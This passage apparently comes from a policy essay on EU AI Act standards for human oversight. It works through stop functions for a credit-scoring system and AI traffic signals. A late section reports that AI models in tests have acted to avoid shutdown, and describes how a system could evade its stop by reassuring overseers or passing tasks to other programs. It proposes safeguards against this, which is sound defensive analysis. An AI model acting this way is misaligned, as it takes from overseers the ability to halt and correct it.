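The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting and checks the result, but that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It also argued that the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. It added that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

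This reading of the judgment is defensible, but in practice the public gains a right to read the standard only after the main choices have been made. Anyone may comment during the enquiry, as the Commission points out, but the October 2025 measures made those comments less useful. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also apply to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

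The Commission addressed industry's weight in JTC 21 by citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates the committee, but it is hard to check because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Some of the "independent" experts may also be the kind of consultants whose clients the complainant wants identified. The number of experts from each group is also a weak measure of influence, since an expert whose employer pays for every meeting can do far more drafting than a volunteer.

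The Commission could not settle the matter from its own records. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

The evidence about particular groups is better. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ANEC has experts in every working group and says it contributed to that standard from the beginning. Large technology companies therefore did not write the first standard alone. The EU helps fund this involvement through grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, which cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission accepts that stakeholder organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

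It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude companies that build AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of people who know how the systems work. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full but a weak one against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody.

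CEN and CENELEC added that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. But their rules say that working documents should not go to outsiders. Readers of the newsletter can learn what stage a draft has reached, but not who argued for a particular clause on stopping, or why.

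The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions, which she cannot force it to follow.

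The decision mostly supports how the Commission supervises the work. It does not answer the question that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised, because an ombudsman examines how an institution does its job, not whether lawmakers gave the job to the right body. Parliament and national governments can still object to an AI standard after its citation, as France did with the standard for ride-on mowers. France had accident data to support its objection, but similar evidence may be harder to gather for AI, because a rejected job applicant may never learn that a system made a mistake.

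## Designing an AI stop from the draft standard on human oversight

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, separate from the one on logging. In March 2026 the Serbian standards body registered CEN-CENELEC's new project as "Transparency and human oversight", but by the summer the project covered only human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on the draft from 7 August to 7 October. The result of this enquiry does not seem to be public yet.

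DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and offers only the contents list for free. The headings show what each clause covers but not what a provider has to do. They are still useful as design questions for the two examples below, a credit-scoring system and a set of traffic signals. The numbers and answers in these examples are illustrative and do not come from the draft.

### What the draft covers

The main clause in CEN-CENELEC's contents list runs to about 13 pages. A designer could draw these questions from its headings:

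| Heading | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios | What could go wrong, and whom would it hurt? |
| Reaction timeframe | How long does a person have to prevent the harm? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What protects people if nobody can react in time? |
| Overload and conflict | Could the overseer face too many alerts, or could two people give opposite commands? |
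| Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring | Should a person check afterwards, respond to alarms or watch all the time? |
| Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition | What must the overseer be able to do? |
| Testing for automation bias | Do overseers notice when the system is wrong? |

No heading mentions latching or restarting, although the clause on safe state transition may cover both. The four intervention functions take up about two pages in total.

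The headings match what VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expected in February in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), when the text was still part of the logging draft. Moving the text to a separate part therefore probably changed the subject matter very little. However, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another draft in the series, still refers to the logging standard by its old title, which included human oversight.

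Until there is a finished standard, providers can use non-binding advice such as the guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency.

According to CEN-CENELEC, the oversight standard is not specific to any sector, so the same two pages on intervention must suit both a bank and a road network.

### Halting, overriding and reversing

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse loan applications, a high-risk use under the AI Act. Article 14 mentions disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output, as well as halting the system, but defines none of these terms. In their ordinary meanings, they would work like this at the bank:

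| Function | What the overseer does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the system's answer and assesses the application afresh | The system goes on deciding other applications |
| Override | Replaces a refusal with an approval | The next applicant may get the same wrong answer |
| Reverse | Undoes a decision that has already taken effect, such as a cut in someone's credit limit | The system can make the same cut again |
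| Safe state transition | Halts the system in an orderly way | Earlier decisions still stand |

Stopping a conveyor removes most of the danger because the danger comes from its movement. The bank, like the employer whose system sent 300 wrong rejections, also needs to reverse decisions.

### A credit-scoring system with a bad data feed

The bank's system decides 20 applications a minute. One morning a faulty data feed reports every applicant's income as zero, and the system refuses everyone. An overseer notices after 15 minutes and takes another 5 to check the problem and decide to halt the system. The halt itself takes half a minute:

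20 × (15 + 5 + 0.5) = 410 faulty decisions

Noticing the fault in half the time would have prevented 150 of them. Letting the overseer halt the system without phoning a manager, which would cut the decision time from 5 minutes to 1, would have prevented 80. An instant halt would have prevented only 10, so a faster button is the least useful of the three improvements.

Human action can be the slowest step in a stop, even when the danger is in plain sight. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who died ten days after his shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator.

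#### Noticing the fault

No one could prevent the faulty refusals by reading each decision, because at 20 a minute the overseer would have 3 seconds for each. An automatic alert for 20 refusals in a row would work much better. If the bank normally refuses 30% of applicants, and applications are independent, the chance that any given 20 in a row are all refusals is 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 in 100 billion. The alert would go off after one minute. With the same 5 minutes to decide and half a minute to halt, faulty decisions would fall from 410 to 130.

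A subtler fault is much harder to catch. Suppose one applicant in ten is over 60, and an update raises the refusal rate for this group from 30% to 40%. After 50 minutes the system has processed about 100 older applicants and refused 40 of them instead of 30. Even without the fault, at least 40 refusals would occur by chance in about one in 50 such periods, so an alert set at 40 refusals would give a false alarm about once a week in a bank that ran the system for eight hours a day.

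After 200 minutes the evidence is much stronger, with about 160 refusals among 400 older applicants instead of the 120 expected without the fault. By then about 40 people have been refused a loan because of the fault. Halting the system instantly rather than in half a minute would make almost no difference, because only one older applicant arrives in that time, and the fault changes the outcome for one in ten older applicants.

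Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish *real-time oversight* from *systemic oversight*. The missing incomes call for real-time oversight, in which people correct or halt individual outputs before they do harm. The age gap calls for systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many decisions, often over days or weeks, and then retrain or redesign the system.

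#### Putting the decisions right

After the halt, the bank still has 410 decisions to recheck. It normally approves 70% of applicants, so about 290 of these people should have had a loan. At 6 minutes per application, rechecking all 410 would take 41 hours.

That assumes the staff know when the fault began. If they know only that it began in the last two hours, they have to recheck 2,400 applications, which would take 240 hours. Good records can therefore save the bank far more work than a faster halt. CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging has clauses on which events to record, including those that help a deployer monitor the system, and on how long to keep the records.

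Some decisions are hard to reverse even with perfect records. An applicant the bank wrongly refused may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. If the fault had made the system approve everyone instead, the bank would have paid out loans that some customers could not afford, and it could not simply take the money back.

The bank could avoid many reversals by holding each decision for 30 minutes before it takes effect. The oldest faulty decision would be 20.5 minutes old at the halt, so all 410 would still be on hold, and staff could disregard them before any applicant heard from the bank. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls this kind of real-time check the critical window for intervening. A hold would not help with the age gap, which takes hours to detect, and it would annoy customers applying for credit in a shop.

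The halt would also have to hold decisions that are waiting to be sent. If it stopped only the scoring, the waiting refusals would still go out over the next half hour, even though the control panel correctly showed that the system was off.

#### Choosing the safe state and who may halt

Applications keep arriving at 1,200 an hour while the system is down. Deciding them by hand at 6 minutes each would take 120 people, so the realistic safe state is a queue, with a message telling applicants to expect a delay. This is probably safe for a few hours, but less so for somebody who will lose a house purchase without an answer by the end of the day, so staff should be able to pick out urgent cases.

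The bank must also ensure that only authorised staff can halt the system. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The overseer therefore needs to log in, and should do so before an alert sounds, because the system would make 40 more faulty decisions if finding a password took 2 minutes.

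#### Testing the bank's stop

A tester could feed the system false incomes in a trial run and time each step. The results would be as concrete as those from a conveyor test, but someone would still have to choose the limits:

| What a tester could measure | What the designer must decide alone |
|---|---|
| Time from the start of the fault to the alert, and false alerts per month | How large a difference between age groups should trigger an alert |
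| Time from the halt command until the last decision leaves the bank | How many faulty decisions are tolerable, and how long to hold each one |
| Whether the system stays halted when a technician restarts the server | Who may halt it, and who may start it again |
| Share of the planted faulty decisions that staff find and correct | How to compensate people whose decisions the bank cannot fully reverse |

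CEN's draft on risk management leaves choices like these to the provider. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", partly because there are no agreed levels to adopt. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, notes that oversight has no "ground truth" for what is safe enough.

A weak test could miss the problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. The bank's system would pass this check because its button always works, but it could still make 410 faulty decisions before anyone pressed it.

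*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the alternative, in which overseers watch a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. At the bank, such a trial would measure the 15 minutes and the 5 minutes, which matter most. But Langer and colleagues warn that these studies are expensive, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after an update or a change of staff.

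### Traffic signals that cannot simply go dark

Suppose a city lets an AI system set the signals at 12 junctions along a main road. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems also includes safety components used to manage road traffic. If halting the system switched off the lights, drivers approaching at 50 km/h would have to work out for themselves who should go first.

Perez compares two older technologies with related problems. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others on the network. The traffic signals have both problems, because each junction has to change over in the right order and its traffic soon reaches the next junction.

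#### Defining the safe state

A sensible safe state is a *fixed-time plan*, a timetable of red and green lights that doesn't change with traffic. For example, each junction could run a 90-second cycle with 45 seconds of green for the main road, 31 for the side street and a 7-second changeover after each green.

The plan should be stored in a controller at the junction, so that it does not depend on the AI. The AI could send the controller a signal every second, and the controller could start the plan after five missed signals. A server crash would then trigger the safe state without anyone pressing a button, much as the conveyor's brake engages when the power fails.

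A fixed plan can be dangerous at the wrong time. Suppose a junction is 60 m beyond a railway level crossing, which leaves room for about ten waiting cars. If the night plan ran during the rush hour, 15 cars would arrive each minute but only 12 would get through, so the queue would reach the tracks in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The designer therefore needs different plans for different times of day, and a reliable way to choose between them.

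#### The time allowed to reach it

The controller cannot always start the plan at once. If the halt command arrives just as a pedestrian steps out to cross the 14 m main road, she needs 14 seconds to reach the other side at 1 m a second. The controller must let her finish before it gives the main road a green light, because otherwise it would send cars towards her.

A limit of 20 seconds for each junction would allow for this. Coordinating all 12 junctions again, so that drivers meet a run of green lights, might take two more cycles, or 3 minutes. The designer should specify both times, but only the 20-second limit is essential for safety.

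The bank wants its system to halt as fast as possible, but an instant halt could injure someone at the junction. No single halting time would suit both, so a general standard would have to let each provider declare and justify its own maximum halting time.

#### Harm that comes faster than a person can react

The most dangerous fault would be a green light for the main road and the side street at once. If an operator in a control room took 10 seconds to notice the fault and press a button, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 m in that time, and any collision would probably already have happened.

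The protection has to be a separate device at each junction that blocks conflicting greens whatever the AI commands, because neither a better button nor better operator training would solve this. If the device reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 4 m in that time. The device can then start the fixed-time plan and alert the operator. Perez makes the same point about stops in general, that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person.

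The AI Act supports this approach in its preamble. *Recital 73* calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system itself cannot override.

Such a constraint is also easy to test. If a junction has eight sets of lights, each either green or not, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. A tester can try them all and confirm that the device allows only the safe ones, whereas no one could try every possible loan application. The blocking device can be this concrete because it is simple and does not depend on AI.

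Other harms at the same junctions leave more time, so they need different kinds of protection:

| Harm | Time before it happens | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting green lights | A few seconds at most | A device that blocks them without waiting for a person |
| A queue that reaches the railway | About 3 minutes | An alert, and an overseer who can start a suitable fixed-time plan |
| One district that always waits longest | Weeks | A regular review of waiting times |

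In the middle row, the overseer may have much less than 200 seconds to respond. If the AI lets the queue grow as fast as the unsuitable night plan would, and the alert goes off when five cars are waiting, 100 seconds have already passed. Starting a new plan may take another 20, which leaves the overseer 80 seconds to understand the alert and act. If alerts came from three junctions at once, the overseer would have less than 27 seconds for each. The designer could add staff, set the alert to go off sooner or let the controller change plans by itself.

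#### Overrides, restarts and unnecessary halts

An overseer may also need to override a single junction, for example to give an ambulance a green light. If a colleague halts the whole system while this is happening, the two commands conflict. Machinery law gives stop controls priority over start controls, but here it may be safer to let the ambulance through before that junction starts its plan. Reversing is hardly relevant, because nobody can undo a collision.

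Stopping too often also has drawbacks. If the fixed-time plan delays 6,000 drivers an hour by one minute each, every hour in the safe state wastes 100 hours of people's time. Disruptive stops may also make people hesitate to stop the system, as on the conveyor. Perez argues that rules on stopping should weigh the risk of stopping too little against the risk of stopping too much.

The designer also has to decide when the AI may resume control. None of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume, but he describes one case of a staged return. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models after someone discovered a way around their safeguards and the US government issued an order in response. Access returned in stages and was restored worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block that method.

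The city could do something similar on a smaller scale. Engineers could find the cause, replay the traffic that led to the fault and then return the junctions to the AI one at a time, watching for a day after each one. Returning all 12 junctions would take 12 days, which may be longer than necessary after a broken cable but not long enough after an unexplained fault.

#### Testing the signals

Testers could do much of this work on a closed site or in a simulation, without endangering anyone:

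| What a tester could measure | What the designer must decide alone |
|---|---|
| Time from the halt command to the start of the plan, at every point in the 90-second cycle | Which plan is safe at each time of day and in unusual traffic |
| Whether any changeover cuts short a pedestrian's crossing time | What walking speed to assume, since 1 m a second is too fast for some people |
| Whether the device blocks every unsafe combination of lights | What the junction should do if the blocking device itself fails |
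| Whether the plan starts when the AI server or its connection fails | When the AI may take over again, and who approves it |
| How many simultaneous alerts an overseer can handle | How much delay the city should accept to avoid a rare accident |

The test result can depend heavily on the assumed walking speed. At 0.7 m a second, the pedestrian needs 20 seconds to cross, which uses up the whole time limit for starting the plan. A tester who used the designer's figure of 1 m a second would pass the signals, but a slower walker could still be in the road when the cars got their green light.

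## Judging whether the AI Act can repeat the result

Machinery law describes an emergency stop in general terms, yet manufacturers across Europe fit much the same red button. Six conditions helped to produce that result, and AI meets them only in part:

| Condition | Emergency stop on a machine | Stop on a high-risk AI system, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific legal default | Required unless an exemption applies | Required "as appropriate and proportionate" |
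| Agreed safe state | Usually no movement | Differs between systems, and often needs staff to take over |
| Measurable result | Stopping distance and failure rate | Halting time is easy to measure, but an overseer's alertness is not |
| Settled engineering practice | Latching red buttons since at least 1974 | Long practice in halting software, little in overseeing its decisions about people |
| Standards for particular products | Type-C standards | One clause on biometric systems in a draft |
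| Ready-made components | On sale worldwide | No cited standard to build them to |

This list omits the presumption of conformity because American factories use similar stop buttons without it. The presumption may matter more for AI, since providers have no familiar design to rely on.

### How much a standard can add to the law

Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, classify the AI Act's oversight rules by how strongly they bind (must, should or may) and by whether they are "strict", so that a company can apply them directly, or "variable", so that the company has to decide what they mean in practice. They find that most of the rules are strong but variable. The provider must take oversight measures, but its own risk analysis largely determines which ones.

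They count the stop button among the strict duties. This seems generous, because the AI Act requires it only "as appropriate and proportionate". A standard could remove the doubt by copying machinery law and requiring a stop on every system that acts without a person's approval, unless the provider records why a stop would not reduce the risk.

Lawyers disagree about how much standards may add to the Act's requirements. Ho-Dac and Martinez think a standard may refine or even strengthen the Act's oversight duties but may not weaken them. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's rules against discrimination, accepts that standards committees have considerable discretion but doubts that they can always demand more than the Act does.

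The disagreement probably matters little for latching and restarting. A system that restarts by itself after ten seconds has not "come to a halt" in any useful sense, so a clause requiring it to stay stopped only clarifies Article 14. Requiring a stop on every autonomous system would go beyond the article, but the standard is voluntary, and a provider that objected could still defend a different design.

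The greater danger is that the drafters add too little. Kaminski (2026) calls the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" around softer technical standards. Machinery law leaves less to standards, at least for stopping, because the law itself covers latching and restarting. If JTC 21 omits them, no other rule in the AI Act clearly covers them.

### The safe state and the staff it needs

AI systems that rank emergency calls by urgency are on the Act's high-risk list. If one handled 60 calls an hour and a person needed three minutes to assess each call, three people could take over during a halt. With only one on duty, 40 callers would be waiting after an hour, and someone with a heart attack might be behind someone with a broken wrist.

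The stop function could work perfectly and still leave callers in danger. A conveyor comes with its own brake, but the software does not come with the three trained call handlers needed to take over, and a product standard cannot supply them.

A standard can require the provider to state how many people the buyer will need, and can require a test of whether calls reach a person within, say, ten seconds of the halt. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, takes roughly this view of oversight. It says that standards may not be able to prescribe measures for every system, but should set clear requirements for how providers select, implement and test them, and that the results should be verifiable.

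EN ISO 13850 sets no stopping time, which is a good precedent for leaving the figures open. But machinery law still requires a stop "as quickly as possible", and the AI Act does not. If a standard only required AI providers to declare a halting time, a provider could declare 50 minutes and comply.

### General rules and sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make the best case that the machinery approach can transfer to AI in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They accept that no general AI standard can set thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. They propose that general standards supply the methods and kinds of evidence, and that a "profile" for each sector set its own limits. Type-B and type-C machinery standards work together in a similar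 way.

For stopping, the general standard could require a named safe state, a maximum halting time, a deliberate restart and a record of every halt. Profiles would fill in the details. These two are invented, but they show how concrete the result could be:

| Rule | Profile for emergency calls | Profile for exam marking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Every call goes to a person | Unreleased marks stay on hold |
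| Maximum halting time | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Before a restart | The system ranks a set of recorded calls correctly | Teachers re-mark a sample of scripts |
| Record of the halt | Time of the halt and each caller's wait | Time of the halt and any marks already released |

An inspector could check most of this with a stopwatch and a log file. Neither profile needs a physical button, so the lack of a single standard device is a weak objection to repeating the result under the AI Act.

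Few such profiles exist. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, reviewed the state of the standards, and found that most sectors had no AI standards of their own. The exceptions included a British standard for validating AI in healthcare and an international specification for AI in road vehicles, neither written for the AI Act.

The draft standard on human oversight does contain something like a profile for remote biometric identification systems. Judging by CEN-CENELEC's contents list, a separate clause sets requirements for the independence and competence of the people who review matches. Article 14 also gives a number only for biometric identification, where it requires two people to confirm a match. The drafters seem to have found it easier to be specific where the law already was.

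Time is also short. Kilian and colleagues reported that companies needed at least 12 months to implement the standards and would have only about six. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, so he is not neutral, but the EU has since postponed the duties. Even so, if the oversight standard moves as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it in about August 2027. That would leave recruitment companies four months to implement it, and a sector profile would take longer.

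A late standard can still work. CEN published EN 418 three years after the first machinery directive, and emergency stops spread anyway, but German factories already had the kind of button it described.

### Old engineering, new judgements

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards on Substack, says the EU has asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* that AI developers, unlike doctors, lack a long professional history and proven methods for turning ethical principles into practice.

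Both points apply more to judging an AI system's decisions than to halting it. For decades, engineers have shut down servers, revoked passwords and restored databases from backups. A standard on how to halt a system could set down these practices, much as EN 418 did for those of machine builders.

It could also create a market for components. One useful component would be a gateway that every outgoing message must pass through. On command, the gateway would close, hold the waiting messages and stay closed until an authorised person opened it. A supplier could design and test this once, then sell it to providers of recruitment, benefits and exam systems. A system that writes straight into a customer's database would need a different component.

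Small providers would gain most. Kilian and colleagues put the price of a typical standard at €100 to €300, so the 35 or so then planned for the AI Act would cost between €3,500 and €10,500, before any engineering work. They also describe a German project to write standards that software can read and apply, which could make some tests automatic. Automatic tests would clearly suit measurements such as how long a gateway takes to close, but it is less clear that they could assess an overseer's judgement.

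### Agreeing how to stop without agreeing when

Laux and colleagues observe that people can easily agree on avoiding deaths but find it much harder to negotiate an acceptable level of bias in training data. If an exam system gives pupils in one region marks that are 2% lower on average, the overseer has to decide whether this is a fault or a real difference in the pupils' work, and experts may disagree.

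They expect standards bodies to avoid such questions by following existing consensus. Their main example is ISO 26000, on the social responsibility of organisations. ISO's consumer committee wanted a standard that auditors could certify companies against. An advisory group with a wider membership recommended guidance instead, and warned ISO to stay away from issues that only politics can resolve. ISO took that advice, so nobody can certify a company to ISO 26000.

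The AI drafters cannot rely on guidance in the same way, because the JRC points out that guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity. They could still write a standard about process. For data quality, ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to set its own criteria and gives no benchmark. Laux and colleagues fear that certificates would then create a false sense of safety, since the hard choice would have passed unnoticed to the developer.

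Their alternative is "ethical disclosure by default". Every provider would run a minimum set of tests and publish the results in a standard form, and local people with the legitimacy to choose would set the limits. This suits stopping rather well, because a school comparing two exam systems could see how long each takes to halt, how many marks it releases before halting, and how often overseers noticed planted errors. The disclosures would help pupils less, because they do not choose the system.

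The objection that values are contested is strong, but it mostly concerns *when* to stop. Two teachers who disagree about the 2% gap can still agree that, once the school decides to halt the system, no more marks should go out and it should stay off. A committee could write clauses requiring both without settling what fairness means.

### Systems that change after the test

Unlike a lathe's stop button, an AI system may change from one week to the next, and even without an update it can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to define reproducibility as keeping measured properties within set limits, rather than as producing identical outputs. To test a stop function this way, an engineer might halt the system 1,000 times under different loads and report the longest stopping time.

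They also want providers to decide in advance which changes call for a new assessment. That could depend on how the provider builds the stop. If a separate gateway halts the system, updating the model should not change the halting time, and a quick check would be enough. Updates are more likely to affect the alarms, because thresholds that caught the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's. A provider that updates its system every two weeks would have to test the alarms 26 times a year. It could automate those tests, but it could hardly run trials with human overseers that often.

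### Whether the overseer acts in time

In a commentary on Article 14, Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, examines how effective oversight depends on the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and the environment they work in. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the commentary alongside an interview with her. In the interview, Fink says that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output but are better at giving those affected a hearing. She thinks officials are set up for failure when they are formally responsible for a decision but lack the time or understanding to influence it.

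A small calculation shows how checking can backfire. Let a system make 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. The overseer corrects half of the wrong ones but also overturns 3% of the 980 right ones:

10 errors missed + 29 errors introduced = 39 errors

The overseer has nearly doubled the number of mistakes. Ho-Dac and Martinez suggest that a standard could include a method for comparing how often the person and the system would each decide badly, and the consequences of those mistakes. In a case like this one, the method would favour an overseer who watches for patterns and can halt the system but does not review every decision. This role also fits the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, where an overseer is prepared and able to intervene without having to take part in each decision.

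Watching for patterns has its own weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to defer to machines. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites research demonstrating it in medicine, the military, personnel selection and public administration, and notes that aviation researchers knew of it long before modern AI. This evidence is broad, but standards writers cannot take a miss rate from it, because the bias depends on the system's design and the overseer's working conditions.

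Article 14 also places its duty on the provider, although the bias appears at the deployer, where the overseer works. The duty is only to enable awareness of the bias, so a warning on the screen might satisfy it without changing what the overseer does. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty is hard to enforce, because showing that somebody relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision was. They propose that standards refer to the current state of research. CEN-CENELEC's draft may go further, as it has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

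#### What it would take to measure this

Planted faults solve part of the problem, since the tester knows the right answer. The difficulty is the number of trials. With yearly tests, the example conveyor's stop could fail about once in 170 emergency presses. To show with 95% confidence that overseers miss no more than one fault in 170, a tester would need them to catch 508 planted faults in a row:

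(1 − 1/170)⁵⁰⁸ ≈ 0.05

At one fault an hour, testing an overseer on 508 faults would take 508 hours, whereas a computer could press a software stop 508 times overnight. If the tester accepted a miss rate of one in 20, the overseer would only have to catch 59 faults in a row, which is realistic, but somebody would have to decide that one in 20 was good enough. The test would probably also overstate how well overseers perform, because a person who finds a fault every hour is more alert than one who has seen none for months.

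This comparison is a little unfair to AI. The conveyor figure covers only the equipment, and machinery standards have never included a measure of whether anyone presses the button. They can leave this out because the danger is normally visible and anybody may press the button, whereas an AI system usually has one authorised overseer, looking at a screen.

A standard that avoids the human part would be easy to meet. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable requirements, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the provider justifies it afterwards. They suggest starting with a checklist and running trials with people where the checklist gives unclear results. This seems the most practical approach, and it would reserve the trial with 59 faults for systems where missing a fault does serious harm.

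Some systems act faster than a person can react, and Kilian and colleagues give the example of financial algorithms. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, ask how a company can meet such demanding oversight rules with a product meant to save money by deciding on its own. They point to an earlier EU expert group, which accepted that more testing could make up for weaker human supervision. Ho-Dac and Martinez would add an automatic interruption when the system detects a serious anomaly. Both measures are sensible and engineers can test them, but the person then has little to do with stopping the system.

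### When the system affects its own stopping

In some tests, AI models have acted to avoid or delay being shut down. This is a different problem from a stop function that fails, and a standard focused on the human operator might not cover it.

Such a standard covers whether the overseer can easily find the control and has the authority to use it, and whether the system then halts. It treats the system as equipment that either works or fails. A lathe may fail to stop because a contact has welded shut, but it can't detect that someone is about to press the button, whereas an AI system might.

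The reliability figures assume that the stop channels fail independently. If two channels each fail once in 170 presses, both should fail together only once in 28,900. That calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can disable both, and an AI system with access to its own controls could be that cause. An ordinary test might not reveal the problem, because a system that stops for the tester may behave differently when stopping would leave a task unfinished.

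Ho-Dac and Martinez propose that standards require a system to be configured so that it cannot ignore a human command. This is a good start, but a system that obeys the command could still influence whether anyone gives it and what happens afterwards. It might give the overseer a reassuring explanation of an odd result, so that nobody presses the button. If someone does press it, a task that the system had already passed to another program could carry on.

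The Act's cybersecurity rule addresses attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system. The system itself is not a third party, so the rule does not clearly close the gap. The preamble calls for constraints that a system cannot override, but a preamble alone creates no duty. No heading in the draft oversight standard mentions the problem, although the clause on identifying risk scenarios could cover it.

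Engineers already use a suitable principle in the direct-opening switch, which forces its contacts apart. An AI equivalent would keep the stop on separate equipment that the AI system has no permission to change. Using the stop would cut off the system's access to email, payments and other programs, whatever the system did. The alarms would also need a source of information other than the system's own reports on its work.

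Bisconti and Galisai recommend adversarial testing by teams independent of the developers. To test a stop function, such a team could give the system a strong reason to continue and then try to halt it. This is probably excessive for a tool that ranks job applications in one batch and then closes, but it makes much more sense for an agent that runs for days and can start other programs.

### On paper, in a test and in use

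The school's exam-marking system has a stop on paper if the instructions say that the exams officer can halt the marking. An auditor could tick "There is a stop button", which Langer and colleagues quote as an example of a checklist item, without knowing whether the button holds back marks that are already waiting to go out.

The stop passes a test if an engineer presses the button, the marks stop within a minute and the system stays off after a server restart. That is real evidence, and a good standard could require it from every provider.

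The stop works in use only if, on an ordinary day in August, the officer notices that the marks look wrong, believes it, and is willing to delay the results of several hundred pupils. If the head teacher has said that results must go out at nine, the officer may not press the button, even if it works perfectly. A machine's emergency stop can also fail in use, for example if someone in the factory parks a trolley in front of it.

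Schools could find out with drills, for example by secretly adding a batch of scripts with deliberately wrong marks once a term. At three drills a year, one school would need almost 20 years to collect 59 results. Twenty schools with the same system could collect them in a year if the provider pooled their records. This would not need a new law, because the Act already requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, partly with data from deployers. The pooled results would be better evidence about the product than about any one school, where a nervous officer might still hesitate.

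The presumption of conformity covers only the stop that was tested. If the exams officer had no power to delay the results, the provider could still keep its presumption under Article 14. The authority would have to pursue the school under Article 26, whose duties the presumption does not cover.
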